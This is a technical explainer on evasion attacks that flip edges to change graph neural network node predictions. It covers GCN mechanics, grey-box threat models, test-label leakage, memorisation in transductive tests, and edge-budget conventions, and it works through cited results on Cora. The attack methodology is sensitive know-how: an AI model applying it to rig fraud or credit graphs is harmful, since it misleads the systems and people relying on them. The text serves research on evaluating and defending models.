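# Grey-box evasion attacks on graph neural networks by changing edges

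## How graph neural networks use edges to classify nodes

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the members of a network, such as the users of a social platform or the papers in a citation index. It bases its predictions on a description of each member and a list of the links between members. Someone can therefore change its predictions by adding or removing a few links, without altering the model itself. Doing this after the model has finished training is an evasion attack. The attack is grey-box if the attacker sees the network and the training labels but not the model's trained parameters.

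### Papers, citations and a few known topics

A graph, or network, is a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. Much of the research on attacks uses Cora, a small citation network whose nodes are 2,708 research papers and whose edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes, which are topics such as neural networks or probabilistic methods. Each paper also has 1,433 features that record which words appear in it.

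Two matrices represent the graph. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per word. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, with A_uv = 1 if an edge joins papers u and v, and 0 if not. Researchers commonly ignore which paper cites which, so A_uv = A_vu. Nearly all the entries of A are 0. Cora's papers form about 3.67 million pairs, but only 0.15% of them have an edge, so each paper has about four edges on average. An edge flip adds an absent edge or removes a present one. Because so few pairs have an edge, an attacker on Cora has over 600 times as many possible additions as removals.

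Node classification is the task of predicting every node's class from the labels of a few. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) tested a model on Cora, a network of papers linked by citations. They trained it on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and it classified 81.5% of 1,000 other papers correctly. A neural network that used the same words but no citations got 55.1%. Using the citations raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points on Cora, 24 on CiteSeer and 8 on PubMed, which are also citation networks.

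Edges help classify nodes because connected nodes tend to share a class, a tendency called homophily. The usual measure is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. *DuConTE* (2026) gives 0.81 for Cora and 0.745 for CiteSeer. Cora's figure would be about 0.14 if citations were unrelated to topic and its seven topics were equally common. Graphs that lack homophily are called heterophilous. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, note that standard graph neural networks implicitly assume homophily and perform worse without it. They also warn that the measure is an average over the whole graph, and that a single graph routinely contains both homophilous and heterophilous neighbourhoods.

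A model that ignores edges is immune to edge flips, but on Cora its accuracy is only 55.1%. If an attack pushes a graph neural network below that level on the same test papers, using the citations gives lower accuracy than ignoring them.

### The two-layer graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. In its two-layer form it is a single formula:

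Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

The first layer multiplies X by W₀, a matrix of trained weights, which reduces each paper's 1,433 word entries to a short list of numbers, 16 in Kipf and Welling's experiments. Multiplying by Â then replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum of its own list and the lists of the papers it shares an edge with, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. In the second layer, W₁ converts the 16 numbers into seven, one per class, and Â mixes them across the edges again. Softmax then rescales each row so that its seven entries are positive and sum to one. Row v of the result, Z, holds the class probabilities for paper v, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

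Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Every node first gains an edge to itself, called a self-loop, so that its own features count. Then each entry is scaled:

Â_ij = 1 / √(d_i d_j) if i and j share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise

Here d_i is the number of edges at node i, counting the self-loop once. The scaling keeps nodes with many edges from dominating the sums.

Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ so that the model gives the 140 labelled papers high probabilities for their true classes. On Cora, the two matrices contain about 23,000 weights, none of which is specific to a particular paper or citation. A and X are inputs, so anyone who runs the trained model can feed in a different A and get a new set of predictions from the same weights. Evasion attacks exploit this by changing the input after training.

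Adding or removing the edge between nodes u and v changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, A_uv and A_vu, as Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. It also changes the nodes' edge counts, d_u and d_v, and therefore the weight of every other edge at those two nodes. A new edge gives each node a new neighbour and reduces the weight of its existing ones.

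The formula also limits how far a change can spread. Each multiplication by Â moves information across one edge, and the formula has two of them. Without the ReLU, the edges would enter the formula only as Â², whose entry for nodes u and v is the sum of Â_uk Â_kv over all nodes k. That sum is zero unless v is within two steps, or hops, of u. The ReLU does not extend this reach, because it acts on each number separately. The prediction for a paper therefore depends only on that paper, its neighbours and their neighbours.

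In a two-layer GCN, flipping an edge can change the prediction for node v only if at least one end of that edge is within two hops of v. The edge doesn't have to touch v. If a neighbour of v gains an edge to a paper on a different topic, that paper's words can affect the prediction for v through the neighbour. Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack when the attacker changes only other nodes and their edges, and a direct attack when the attacker changes the target itself. A GCN with L layers extends the limit to L hops, and some newer designs pass information across the whole graph at once.

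The GCN dates from 2016 but is still widely used, so attacks on it remain relevant. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) describes two layers as the most common choice in practice, since deeper GCNs tend to make all nodes look alike. The design also remains competitive with newer ones. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024), older graph neural networks, including the GCN, took first place on 17 of 18 datasets after their settings were tuned.

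### How a few edges flip a prediction

A much simpler model makes the effect easy to calculate by hand. Each node has a score, and the model averages a node's score with the scores of its neighbours. The model picks the correct class if the average is positive and a wrong class if it is negative.

Suppose a node scores 1.0 and its two neighbours score 0.8 and 0.6. The average is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, which is comfortably correct. If an attacker adds an edge to a node that scores −1.5 and clearly belongs to another class, the average falls to 0.9 / 4 = 0.225, which is still correct. Adding a second neighbour at −1.5 lowers the average to −0.6 / 5 = −0.12 and flips the prediction, even though the node's own features and its score of 1.0 haven't changed.

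A node with more neighbours holds out longer. Let it score 1.0 again, with eight neighbours at 0.7, for an average of 6.6 / 9, or about 0.73. Four added neighbours at −1.5 bring this down to 0.05, and it takes a fifth to push it to −0.06. The second node started with a slightly lower average than the first and still needed five additions instead of two. What matters in this model is the sum of the scores, since dividing by the number of nodes cannot change the sign. The first node had a sum of 2.4 for the attacker to cancel and the second had 6.6. (Relative to the edges they already had, the order reverses: two additions doubled the first node's edges, while five added to eight is an increase of 63%. So it makes a difference whether an attacker's allowance is a fixed number or a share of existing edges.)

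Removing edges would not have helped the attacker against either node, because all their original neighbours had positive scores. Removing edges works on nodes that need their neighbours' scores to be classified correctly. For example, a node at −0.5 with neighbours at 0.8 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.2. Without the edge to the neighbour at 0.8, the average falls to −0.1.

The averaging model is rough but reasonable, since one round of mixing already brings most of the benefit of using edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 70.8% accuracy for a GCN with one layer and 79.8% for one with two, against 53% and 56% for networks of the same depth without edges. The example's main omission is that a GCN gives less weight to neighbours with more edges. Counting self-loops, if the target has four edges after the attack, a new neighbour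 that also has four gets a weight of 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25, while one with 100 gets 1/√(4 × 100) = 0.05. The choice of which node to connect to the target therefore depends on that node's number of edges as well as its class.

Real GCNs can misclassify a node after losing a single edge. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a trained GCN by letting an attacker delete one edge within two hops of each test node. Accuracy on Cora was 81.0% before the attack, 78.5% after deleting an edge at random, and 70.7% after trying every permitted deletion and keeping the worst. So for about one test paper in ten, removing one citation could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The effect was smaller on a graph of 2.4 million nodes built from one day of e-commerce transactions, where the worst single deletion lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%.

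For added edges, the closest match to the hand calculation is a baseline from Zügner and colleagues, which connects a target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes, without any optimisation. A target with d edges receives d + 2 new ones. On a version of Cora, this reduced the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 61%. However, the GCN was trained from scratch on the changed graph, so this was a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack.

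### Evasion and poisoning, targeted and global

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the victim model, the network under attack, has been trained on the original. The victim then makes its predictions on the changed graph with the same weights. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the victim is trained, so the edge changes can corrupt its weights as well as its input.

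The same edge flips can be used for evasion and poisoning, so the results are easy to confuse. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested each attack in both settings. One of these was Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues, which they limited to one flip per target against a GCN that had classified the targets correctly. On Cora, 29.6% of the targets were misclassified under evasion and 33.5% under poisoning. On CiteSeer, 28.1% were misclassified under evasion and 36.4% under poisoning. Mistaking the poisoning results for evasion results would therefore overstate Nettack's success at evasion on both datasets.

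Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, usually with an allowance of flips for that node alone. A global attack, which much of the literature calls untargeted, tries to lower accuracy over many nodes with one shared allowance. The experiment by Dai and colleagues was targeted, although its result looks like an overall accuracy, because each of the 1,000 test nodes had its own deletion, tested separately. Making all 1,000 deletions together would remove 18% of Cora's edges. A global attack limited to one flip could affect only the nodes around that edge, so overall accuracy would hardly change.

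Research on these attacks began in 2018 with Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, and parallel work by Dai and colleagues. Both considered settings where false links are easy to create. Zügner and colleagues mention fake friendships on social networks, spammers, and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. Dai and colleagues describe a borrower who connects to creditworthy people on Facebook or LinkedIn to look creditworthy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds the example of fake followers, who can help spread false news. In most of these cases, attackers can create links from accounts they control far more easily than they can delete a link between two strangers, so an experiment that lets the attacker flip any edge in the graph assumes a more powerful attacker.

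## Stating what the attacker knows and when the attack happens

The threat model of an attack experiment is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and when the change happens. One such assumption is that the attacker can flip any edge. Papers often reduce the threat model to a label such as "grey-box evasion", but researchers use the same label for quite different attackers.

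### Eight items to check

Eight items account for most of the variation between papers. The table gives the usual answer to each for white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. It follows Jin and colleagues' definitions for the graph, features, training labels, parameters and black-box queries, and common practice for the rest.

| Does the attacker have... | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
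| the graph (A)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the node features (X)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the training labels? | Yes | Yes | No |
| the test labels? | Usually | No | No |
| the victim's architecture? | Yes | Varies | No |
| the victim's parameters? | Yes | No | No |
| queries to the victim? | Not needed | No | Yes |
| control over every edge? | Varies | Varies | Varies |

What the attacker knows determines how an attack can work. A white-box attacker can run the victim model and calculate how each edge flip would change its output. A grey-box attacker lacks the trained weights but has the training data, so it can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. A black-box attacker, as Jin and colleagues define it, has no labels to train on and must learn by querying the victim. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026)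 describes an evasion attacker of this kind, who has no training data and can query the victim only a limited number of times.

Researchers can easily give an attacker queries to the victim model by accident. Dai and colleagues tried every permitted deletion and kept the most damaging one, which required the victim's prediction for each candidate, so a grey-box attacker couldn't have run that search. Researchers can also leak the victim's answers by tuning an attack's settings on the victim's accuracy, or by running several versions and reporting the most damaging one. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rules this out. It uses no victim outputs to train the surrogate, generate the changes, choose settings or select among attacks, and it shows the victim only the finished changes. Any attack described as needing no queries should meet that standard.

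Control over edges is independent of knowledge, since someone may see the whole graph and control very little of it. Zügner and colleagues express this with a set 𝒜 of attacker nodes. If A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, then

A′_uv ≠ A_uv only if u ∈ 𝒜 or v ∈ 𝒜

An attacker who controls a set of nodes can flip only edges that touch at least one of them. On Cora, an attacker who controls five papers can flip 13,525 node pairs, about 0.4% of the 3.67 million in the graph.

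An attack's success can depend heavily on the choice of attacker nodes. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments on Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack. With the same number of changes per target, Nettack cut this to 1% when it could change the target itself, but only to 67% when it could change just five nodes in the target's neighbourhood (an indirect attack). These are also poisoning results, but the indirect attack was harder under evasion too.

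### One attacker, several names

Jin and colleagues' example of a grey-box attacker can see the training labels but not the model's parameters. Ngo and colleagues use the term in the same way in their 2026 benchmark, and add that the attacker may not know the victim's architecture. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) uses the term black-box for almost the same attacker, who knows the entire graph and every label except those of the test nodes, but nothing about the model or its defence. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adopts that benchmark's setting and also calls it black-box.

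Researchers disagree about where the boundary between black-box and grey-box lies. Jin and colleagues do not count an attacker who has the training labels as black-box. Chen and colleagues define black-box as having no access to the model's architecture or parameters, so an attacker who has the labels can still qualify. (The 2021 benchmark and Chen and colleagues both study attackers who insert new nodes instead of rewiring existing ones, but this changes what the attacker controls, not what the attacker knows.) A reader comparing a "black-box" result from 2022 with a "grey-box" result from 2026 could therefore wrongly conclude that the first attacker knew less.

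Xu, Sun and colleagues, in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (2022), sort earlier attacks into five levels:

| | White-box | Grey-box | Restricted black-box | Black-box | Strict black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Full | None | None | None | None |
| Labels | Full | Full | None | None | None |
| Queries | Full | None | None | Full | None |
| Model structure | Full | Limited | Limited | None | None |

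This agrees with Jin and colleagues on what grey-box means and makes the role of queries clearer. From restricted black-box to black-box, the attacker loses some knowledge of the model's structure but gains the right to query it, so the levels don't run steadily from more access to less. The table also has no row for the graph, which even the strict black-box attacker sees, and its single row for labels doesn't separate training labels from test labels.

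Later papers use these names differently. In *PEANUT* (2026), a "restricted black-box" attacker can read the victim's output scores, which the table reserves for plain black-box attackers. In the table, a "strict black-box" attacker has no labels. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), such an attacker has the true labels of a small group of test nodes, but not of the targets, and trains a surrogate on them. Gao and colleagues' "strict black-box" attacker knows the targets' true labels.

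"Grey-box" is just as loose, above all on architecture:

- Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, say that a grey-box attacker typically knows the victim's architecture as well as its training data.
- In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), the attacker knows only a small part of the training data and not the architecture.
- Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, give the attacker access to a trained encoder, the part of a model that turns each node into a list of numbers, but not to its design.
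- In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), it means knowing the graph, and the attacker alters sensor readings and leaves the edges alone.

For edge attacks, architecture is the most important of these differences. An attacker who knows that the victim is a two-layer GCN can train a surrogate of the same design. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to rely on edge flips found on one design also fooling another. So when the surrogate and victim share an architecture, a grey-box result applies to a better-informed attacker than the label "grey-box" alone implies.

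### True test labels

Researchers need the true labels of the test nodes to measure whether an attack worked, but a grey-box attacker doesn't have them. Public datasets such as Cora include every node's label, so only the researchers' own code keeps the test labels out of the attack.

The labels matter because most attacks choose edge flips by optimising a loss, which measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from some set of labels. The general formulas in Zügner and colleagues and in Jin and colleagues allow the label of an attacked node to be either predicted or true, so a paper's formula may not show which labels an attack used. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has to use the surrogate's own predictions for the test nodes, known as pseudo-labels.

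Suppose the surrogate and the victim both classify the same 80 of 100 test nodes correctly. An attacker who has only the surrogate's predictions, or pseudo-labels, must treat all 100 predictions as correct. Some of the edge flips will go to the 20 nodes that the victim already misclassifies, where they achieve nothing or even push a node into its true class. An attacker with the true labels can ignore those 20 nodes and aim every flip at the other 80, so the attack does more damage even though its edge search is no better. If a paper compares this attack with one that used pseudo-labels, part of the difference is due to the labels.

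An attack that uses the true labels can legitimately serve as a reference point. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), which introduced a global poisoning attack called Metattack, includes a version with an "oracle" that supplies all the true test labels. Nobody could carry out this version where the test labels are unknown, so the paper presents it only for comparison. In the other experiments, neither the attacker nor the classifiers have access to the labels of the 90% of nodes treated as unlabelled.

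Gao and colleagues' attack fails this item of the checklist, despite its strict name, because its surrogate trains on the targets' true labels. Knowing the true label can be a fair assumption when the target is a single chosen node, since a fraudster knows that their own account is fraudulent. It is unrealistic for an attacker who wants to lower accuracy over thousands of strangers' accounts and doesn't know their labels.

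Test labels can also be used to choose targets. Zügner and colleagues picked their targets from the test nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly. The predicted and true labels of those nodes are the same, so knowing the true labels did not help the attack itself. But selecting the nodes required the test labels, and the resulting success rates apply only to correctly classified nodes.

Whether the attacker knows the validation labels is a smaller ambiguity. Zügner and colleagues trained their surrogate on 10% of the nodes and used the labels of another 10% to decide when to stop training, so their attacker had labels for 20% of the nodes.

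### Whether the model would be retrained

In an evasion attack, the victim model is trained on the unchanged graph, which may or may not include the test nodes. In transductive learning, the graph includes them. For example, a GCN trained transductively on Cora uses the words and citations of all 2,708 papers, but not the labels of the test papers. In inductive learning, the test nodes and their edges are added only after training.

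Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that evasion attacks are "not realistic" in the transductive case, because transductive learning fits a new model to the training and test data together before making predictions for those same test nodes. If the graph was changed before the predictions, the model also trained on the changed graph, which is poisoning. They tested evasion and found that direct attacks succeeded against almost every target in both evasion and poisoning settings, but they reported only poisoning results after that.

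The argument holds for a one-off analysis, in which a researcher trains a model on a partly labelled graph and uses it to fill in the missing labels. It is less convincing for a service that trains a model and applies it to the current graph for weeks before retraining, because anyone who adds edges between two rounds of training faces fixed parameters. But the graph in such a service would also change for ordinary reasons, as new users join and form links. In a transductive evasion experiment, the test graph differs from the training graph only by the attacker's flips.

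### Perfect robustness by memory

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) proved in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that if the attacker's edge flips are the only difference between the training graph and the test graph, a model can be perfectly robust by ignoring the test graph.

The proof starts from any trained graph neural network f. B(G) is the set of graphs the attacker may produce from the clean graph G. The clean error of f is the number of test nodes it misclassifies on G. Its worst-case error is the largest number it misclassifies on any graph in B(G).

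Now build a second model, f̃, which consists of f and a stored copy of G. Whatever graph f̃ receives at test time, it throws that graph away, puts the stored copy in its place and runs f:

f̃(G̃) = f(G) for every G̃ in B(G)

Whether or not the graph has been attacked, f̃ makes the same predictions that f makes on the clean graph, so its clean error and worst-case error both equal f's clean error. Kipf and Welling's GCN misclassified 185 of 1,000 test papers on Cora. If it used a stored copy of the clean citation graph, it would misclassify the same 185 after any number of edge flips.

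Gosch and colleagues then show that no model can do better. An attacker can choose to change nothing, so B(G) includes G itself, and no model's worst-case error can be lower than its clean error. If the memory is added to a model with the lowest clean error that training can reach, the model's worst-case error equals that clean error. Any other parameters give a clean error at least as high, so their worst-case error is at least as high too. The memory trick is therefore an optimal solution to the problem that adversarial training (training on attacked graphs) addresses through laborious optimisation.

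f̃ has no practical use, since a list of 1,000 stored predictions would do the same job. The proof matters because a transductive evasion test would give f̃ a perfect score, so the test cannot distinguish resistance to attack from memorization. A model can also memorize without being designed to. When Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained a flexible graph neural network with pseudo-labels from the clean graph, its accuracy on Cora started at 82.0% and stayed above 80% even when attackers could flip as many edges as the graph contained. The model had learned to match each paper's words to a memorized pseudo-label and made little use of the citations.

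The proof weakens claims about attacks much less than claims about robustness. An ordinary GCN stores no copy of the graph and computes its predictions from whatever adjacency matrix it receives, so if its accuracy falls in a transductive evasion test, the edge flips caused the fall. If a victim model keeps its accuracy in the same test, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to withstand bad edges or may have memorized the answers.

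### What changes when the test nodes are new

In inductive learning the memory has nothing to offer for a new node. Gosch and colleagues describe the setting as drawing a larger graph G′, which extends the training graph G with nodes the model has never seen, and counting errors on those nodes alone. The quantity to minimise is the average over all the extensions that might occur:

average over G′ of [ max over G̃′ in B(G′) of the errors on the new nodes ]

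In the transductive case, the model could store the one fixed graph. Here, G′ is not known during training. If f̃ replaced G′ with its stored copy of G, it would remove the new papers along with the attacker's flips. To use a new paper's citations to classify it, a model has to read them from the graph it receives, which the attacker may have changed.

A model that ignores all edges is also immune in the inductive setting, with the same large loss of accuracy. A model with a stored copy of G could undo flips between two old nodes if genuine edges between old nodes never change. This condition roughly holds for citations between published papers but clearly not for friendships. In either case, the stored copy does not show which edges of a new node are real.

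Gosch and colleagues create an inductive split by taking 20 labelled nodes per class for training, 20 per class for validation and 10% of all nodes for testing. The rest serve as unlabelled training nodes. On a graph with Cora's 2,708 papers and seven classes, this gives 140 training papers, 140 validation papers, 271 test papers and 2,157 unlabelled ones. The model trains on a graph of 2,297 papers, which excludes the validation and test papers and all their citations. If the excluded papers are chosen at random, this removes about 28% of the edges. The researchers add the validation and test papers only for evaluation, and the attacker changes the graph at that stage. In the transductive version, the training graph has all 2,708 papers, and the test set is the 2,428 without a training or validation label.

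A random split only simulates the arrival of new nodes. For OGB arXiv, a larger citation network, Gosch and colleagues used the dataset's own time-based split. This is closer to deployment, where a model is applied to papers that did not exist when it was trained.

They recommend that all future research on evasion attacks use inductive learning. *EvA* (2025), which presents a search-based evasion attack, avoids the transductive setting, citing their memorisation argument. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) had already used inductive learning, giving attackers the whole graph and defenders the graph without the test nodes. Ngo and colleagues, however, ran their 2026 benchmark transductively. This does not affect their evasion results for Nettack against an undefended GCN, because that GCN had no means of recalling the clean graph, but their results for defended models need more caution.

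### Seeing only part of the graph

Nearly every attack described so far assumes that the attacker can see the entire graph. Zügner and colleagues defend this assumption as a worst case that allows a reliable analysis of a model's vulnerability. The assumption is sensible for testing a defence, since a model that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand the same attacker with less information. However, an attack that succeeds under this assumption is weaker evidence that a real person could carry it out.

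How realistic the assumption is depends on the graph. Citation networks are public, and anyone can download Cora. An outsider to a social network may see some public profiles and their links but not the full list of friendships. Xu and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts credit risk from a network of loans between users. Only the bank's staff use the model, so customers who want a better score cannot query it or see any labels.

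Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack when the attacker sees only part of the graph. They gave it the part of Cora closest to the target, starting with the target's direct neighbours, then adding their neighbours, and so on until the visible part reached a chosen size. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes using only this part. The researchers then copied the changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on the changed graph.

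In direct attacks, where the attacker can add edges to the target, seeing 10% of the graph was enough to do significant damage, although an attacker who saw the whole graph needed fewer changes. Influencer attacks, which don't modify the target itself, required seeing about 75% of the graph and making more changes.

In the version of Cora used, the visible 10% of the graph was the roughly 280 papers nearest to the target. A two-layer GCN's prediction depends only on nodes within two steps, so for most targets the visible part probably included everything that had influenced the original prediction. A random 10% of the graph would be far less useful. The attacker also had few labels to train on, only about 28 if the training labels were evenly spread across the graph. Because the GCN was trained on the changed graph, the experiment shows that poisoning works with partial knowledge, but not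 how much of the graph an evasion attacker needs.

Gao and colleagues do study evasion, and they restrict the attacker's view further. Their attacker sees only each target's edges and the features of the target, its neighbours and a limited set of candidates for new connections. They report competitive success rates against five victim architectures, on graphs with several types of nodes and edges. However, their surrogate learns from the targets' true labels, so the experiment does not show what a grey-box attacker with the same narrow view but without those labels could do.

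Xu and colleagues assume instead that the attacker has only the graph, with no labels, no queries and no knowledge of the model. Their attack chooses the edge flips that most change how information spreads through the graph as a whole. In node classification, it lowered macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, by 5.5%. But finding those flips requires the complete adjacency matrix, which the customers in their bank example would not have either.

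## Setting a limit on edge changes

An attacker with no limit could replace every citation in Cora, and a fall in accuracy would then reveal nothing about the model. Experiments therefore set a budget Δ, the largest number of edge flips the attacker may make:

Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ

A and A′ are the adjacency matrices before and after the attack, so each term is 1 for a flipped pair and 0 otherwise. Zügner et al. and Ngo et al. both use this formula, plus a second sum for changes to node features, which is zero when the attacker changes only edges.

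### Counting each edge once

The condition u < v matters because each flip changes two entries of the matrix, so summing over the whole matrix would count it twice. It is easy to double-count by mistake when a paper states its budget as a perturbation rate ε, meaning a share of the existing edges.

Cora-ML, the version of Cora in Zügner and colleagues' experiments, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, so a 5% budget is 399 flips. Gosch and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, equate 5% of Cora-ML's edges with 798 changes. They give the average degree (edges per node) as 5.68, which is 2 × 7,981 / 2,810, so both papers use the same edge count. The 798 changes are 5% of the 15,962 entries equal to 1 in the adjacency matrix, where each edge appears twice.

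Gosch and colleagues' attacks use the smaller number. They calculate the budget as

Δ = ⌊ε · Σ d_u / 2⌋

where d_u is the degree of node u, the sum covers the attacked nodes, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the attacker targets every node, the degrees add up to 15,962 and a 5% budget is 399. Their algorithm then searches only the upper triangle of the matrix and deducts one from the budget for each complete flip. The figure of 798 is a count of changed matrix entries, and an attacker with ε = 5% can flip 399 edges.

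Other papers also differ in whether they count each edge once or twice. The formula in *EvA* sums the whole matrix of changes, which would count each flip twice, but its search stores each flip as a single position in the upper triangle and so counts it once. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the budget at a share of ‖A‖₁, the sum of the matrix's entries, which is twice the number of edges. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) counts each edge once, and gives 5% as 263 changes for a version of Cora with 5,278 edges. When a paper's text is unclear, the reliable check is to count the differences above the diagonal between the clean and attacked matrices.

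### What the budget is a share of

Even when two papers count flips in the same way, they may take the percentage of different sets of edges. Suppose an attacker targets 281 randomly chosen papers, a tenth of Cora-ML. The usual rules then give very different budgets:

| Rule | Total flips | Flips per attacked node |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all edges | 399 | 1.4 |
| 5% of the edges that touch attacked nodes (*EvA*) | about 75 | 0.27 |
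| 5% of half the attacked nodes' total degree (Gosch and colleagues) | about 39 | 0.14 |
| One flip per target | 1 for each attack | 1 |
| Degree plus two per target (Nettack) | 7.7 for each attack, on average | 7.7 |

The second and third rules differ because most edges that touch an attacked node connect it to a node outside the attacked group. *EvA*'s formula counts such an edge in full, while Gosch and colleagues' formula counts it as half. If the attacker targets every node, the first three rules all give a limit of 399.

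Setting the budget as a share of all edges in the graph favours the attacker when the test set is small, because the attacker can use the whole budget around a few nodes. It also allows more flips per node on dense graphs. A 5% budget allows 187 flips on CiteSeer, which has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges in Zügner and colleagues' version. The same percentage allows 835 flips on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with 1,222 nodes and 16,714 edges. PolBlogs therefore gets over seven times as many flips per node, although its nodes also have more neighbours to outweigh the false ones. Basing the budget on the attacked nodes' own edges removes the dependence on test-set size.

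Targeted attacks often allow a fixed number of edge changes, between one and five. Nodes with few edges are then easier to attack than nodes with many, so the result depends heavily on the choice of targets. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest classification margin (the lead of the true class over the next best), the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this choice may underrepresent high-degree nodes and so inflate success rates. They instead use 50 correctly classified nodes, with ten each for highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and ten at random. This includes more high-degree nodes, but the average is still taken over a deliberate mixture, so it doesn't show how vulnerable a typical node is.

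The size of a fixed budget can also change which attack looks better. In *EvA*'s targeted experiments, an earlier gradient-based attack called PR-BCD did better with one flip, and *EvA*'s evolutionary search did better with two or more.

Nettack limits the attacker to the target's degree plus two edge flips. This compensates for the resistance of high-degree nodes, but it is generous, because the attacker can delete all of the target's links and still add two false ones. In a citation graph, the attacker gets three flips against a paper with one link and 102 against a paper with 100.

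### Limits on each node

A global budget doesn't depend on the size of a node's neighbourhood, so within that budget an attacker can change as many edges as they like around each node they want misclassified. Gosch and colleagues object that this lets the attacker completely rewire many neighbourhoods. They compare their figure of 798 changes with Cora-ML's average degree of 5.68, and note that most nodes have fewer than three edges.

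The objection still holds after the correction to 399 flips. Nettack's budget of degree plus two allows four flips for a node with two edges, so 399 flips are enough to give 99 such nodes the full budget. Gosch and colleagues also found that attackers do concentrate their flips. When they ran PR-BCD against a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the successfully attacked nodes received more false edges than they originally had real ones.

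They therefore add a limit for every node u:

Σ_v |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ ⌊d_u / 2⌋

On OGB arXiv, the larger citation network, node u can take at most ⌊d_u / 4⌋ flips, where d_u is its degree. Each flip counts against the limits of both nodes it touches and against the global budget. On the smaller networks, a node with two or three edges can take one flip, and a node with one edge can take none. This protects low-degree nodes, but it also stops the attacker from connecting a target to a one-edge node. In a GCN, such nodes would be the most heavily weighted new neighbours.

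The local limit matters mainly at large budgets, based on results for two attacks with full access to the model. LR-BCD, which Gosch and colleagues built, respects both limits, while PR-BCD has no local limits. On Cora-ML at ε = 5%, LR-BCD reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy from 82.5% to 66.0%, and PR-BCD reduced it to 66.2%. At ε = 25%, LR-BCD reduced it to 48.5% and PR-BCD to 38.0%. A result at 25% with only a global limit therefore depends partly on changes that a local limit would forbid.

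*EvA* describes the local limit as a cap on how much a node's degree may grow, for example by half. Read literally, this is weaker than Gosch and colleagues' rule, which would allow only two flips at a node with four edges. Under *EvA*'s cap, an attacker could delete all four edges and add four false ones, making eight flips without changing the node's degree.

### Tests for noticeable changes

The number of flipped edges is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the changes. A person can compare an original image with an altered one, but nobody can judge a graph of thousands of nodes by eye. Zügner and colleagues therefore add a statistical test to Nettack, based on the degree distribution, which is how many nodes have one edge, how many have two, and so on.

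In many real networks, this distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^−α. The test has three steps:

1. Estimate α for the clean graph, for the attacked graph and for the two sets of degrees combined. With n nodes of at least some minimum degree d_min, the estimate is α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(d_i / (d_min − ½)).
2. Calculate how probable the observed degrees are if both graphs share one α, and if each has its own. The logarithms of these two likelihoods are l(H₀) and l(H₁).
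3. Compute Λ = −2 l(H₀) + 2 l(H₁), and accept the changes only if Λ is below about 0.004.

A larger Λ is stronger evidence that the two graphs have different distributions. The usual 5% significance test would flag a graph only if Λ exceeded 3.84, almost a thousand times Nettack's threshold of 0.004. Zügner and colleagues chose the lower value because someone looking for tampering would rather investigate too often than too rarely. Even when two samples come from the same power law, Λ exceeds 0.004 in 95% of cases, so an attacked graph must resemble the original more closely than most independent samples would.

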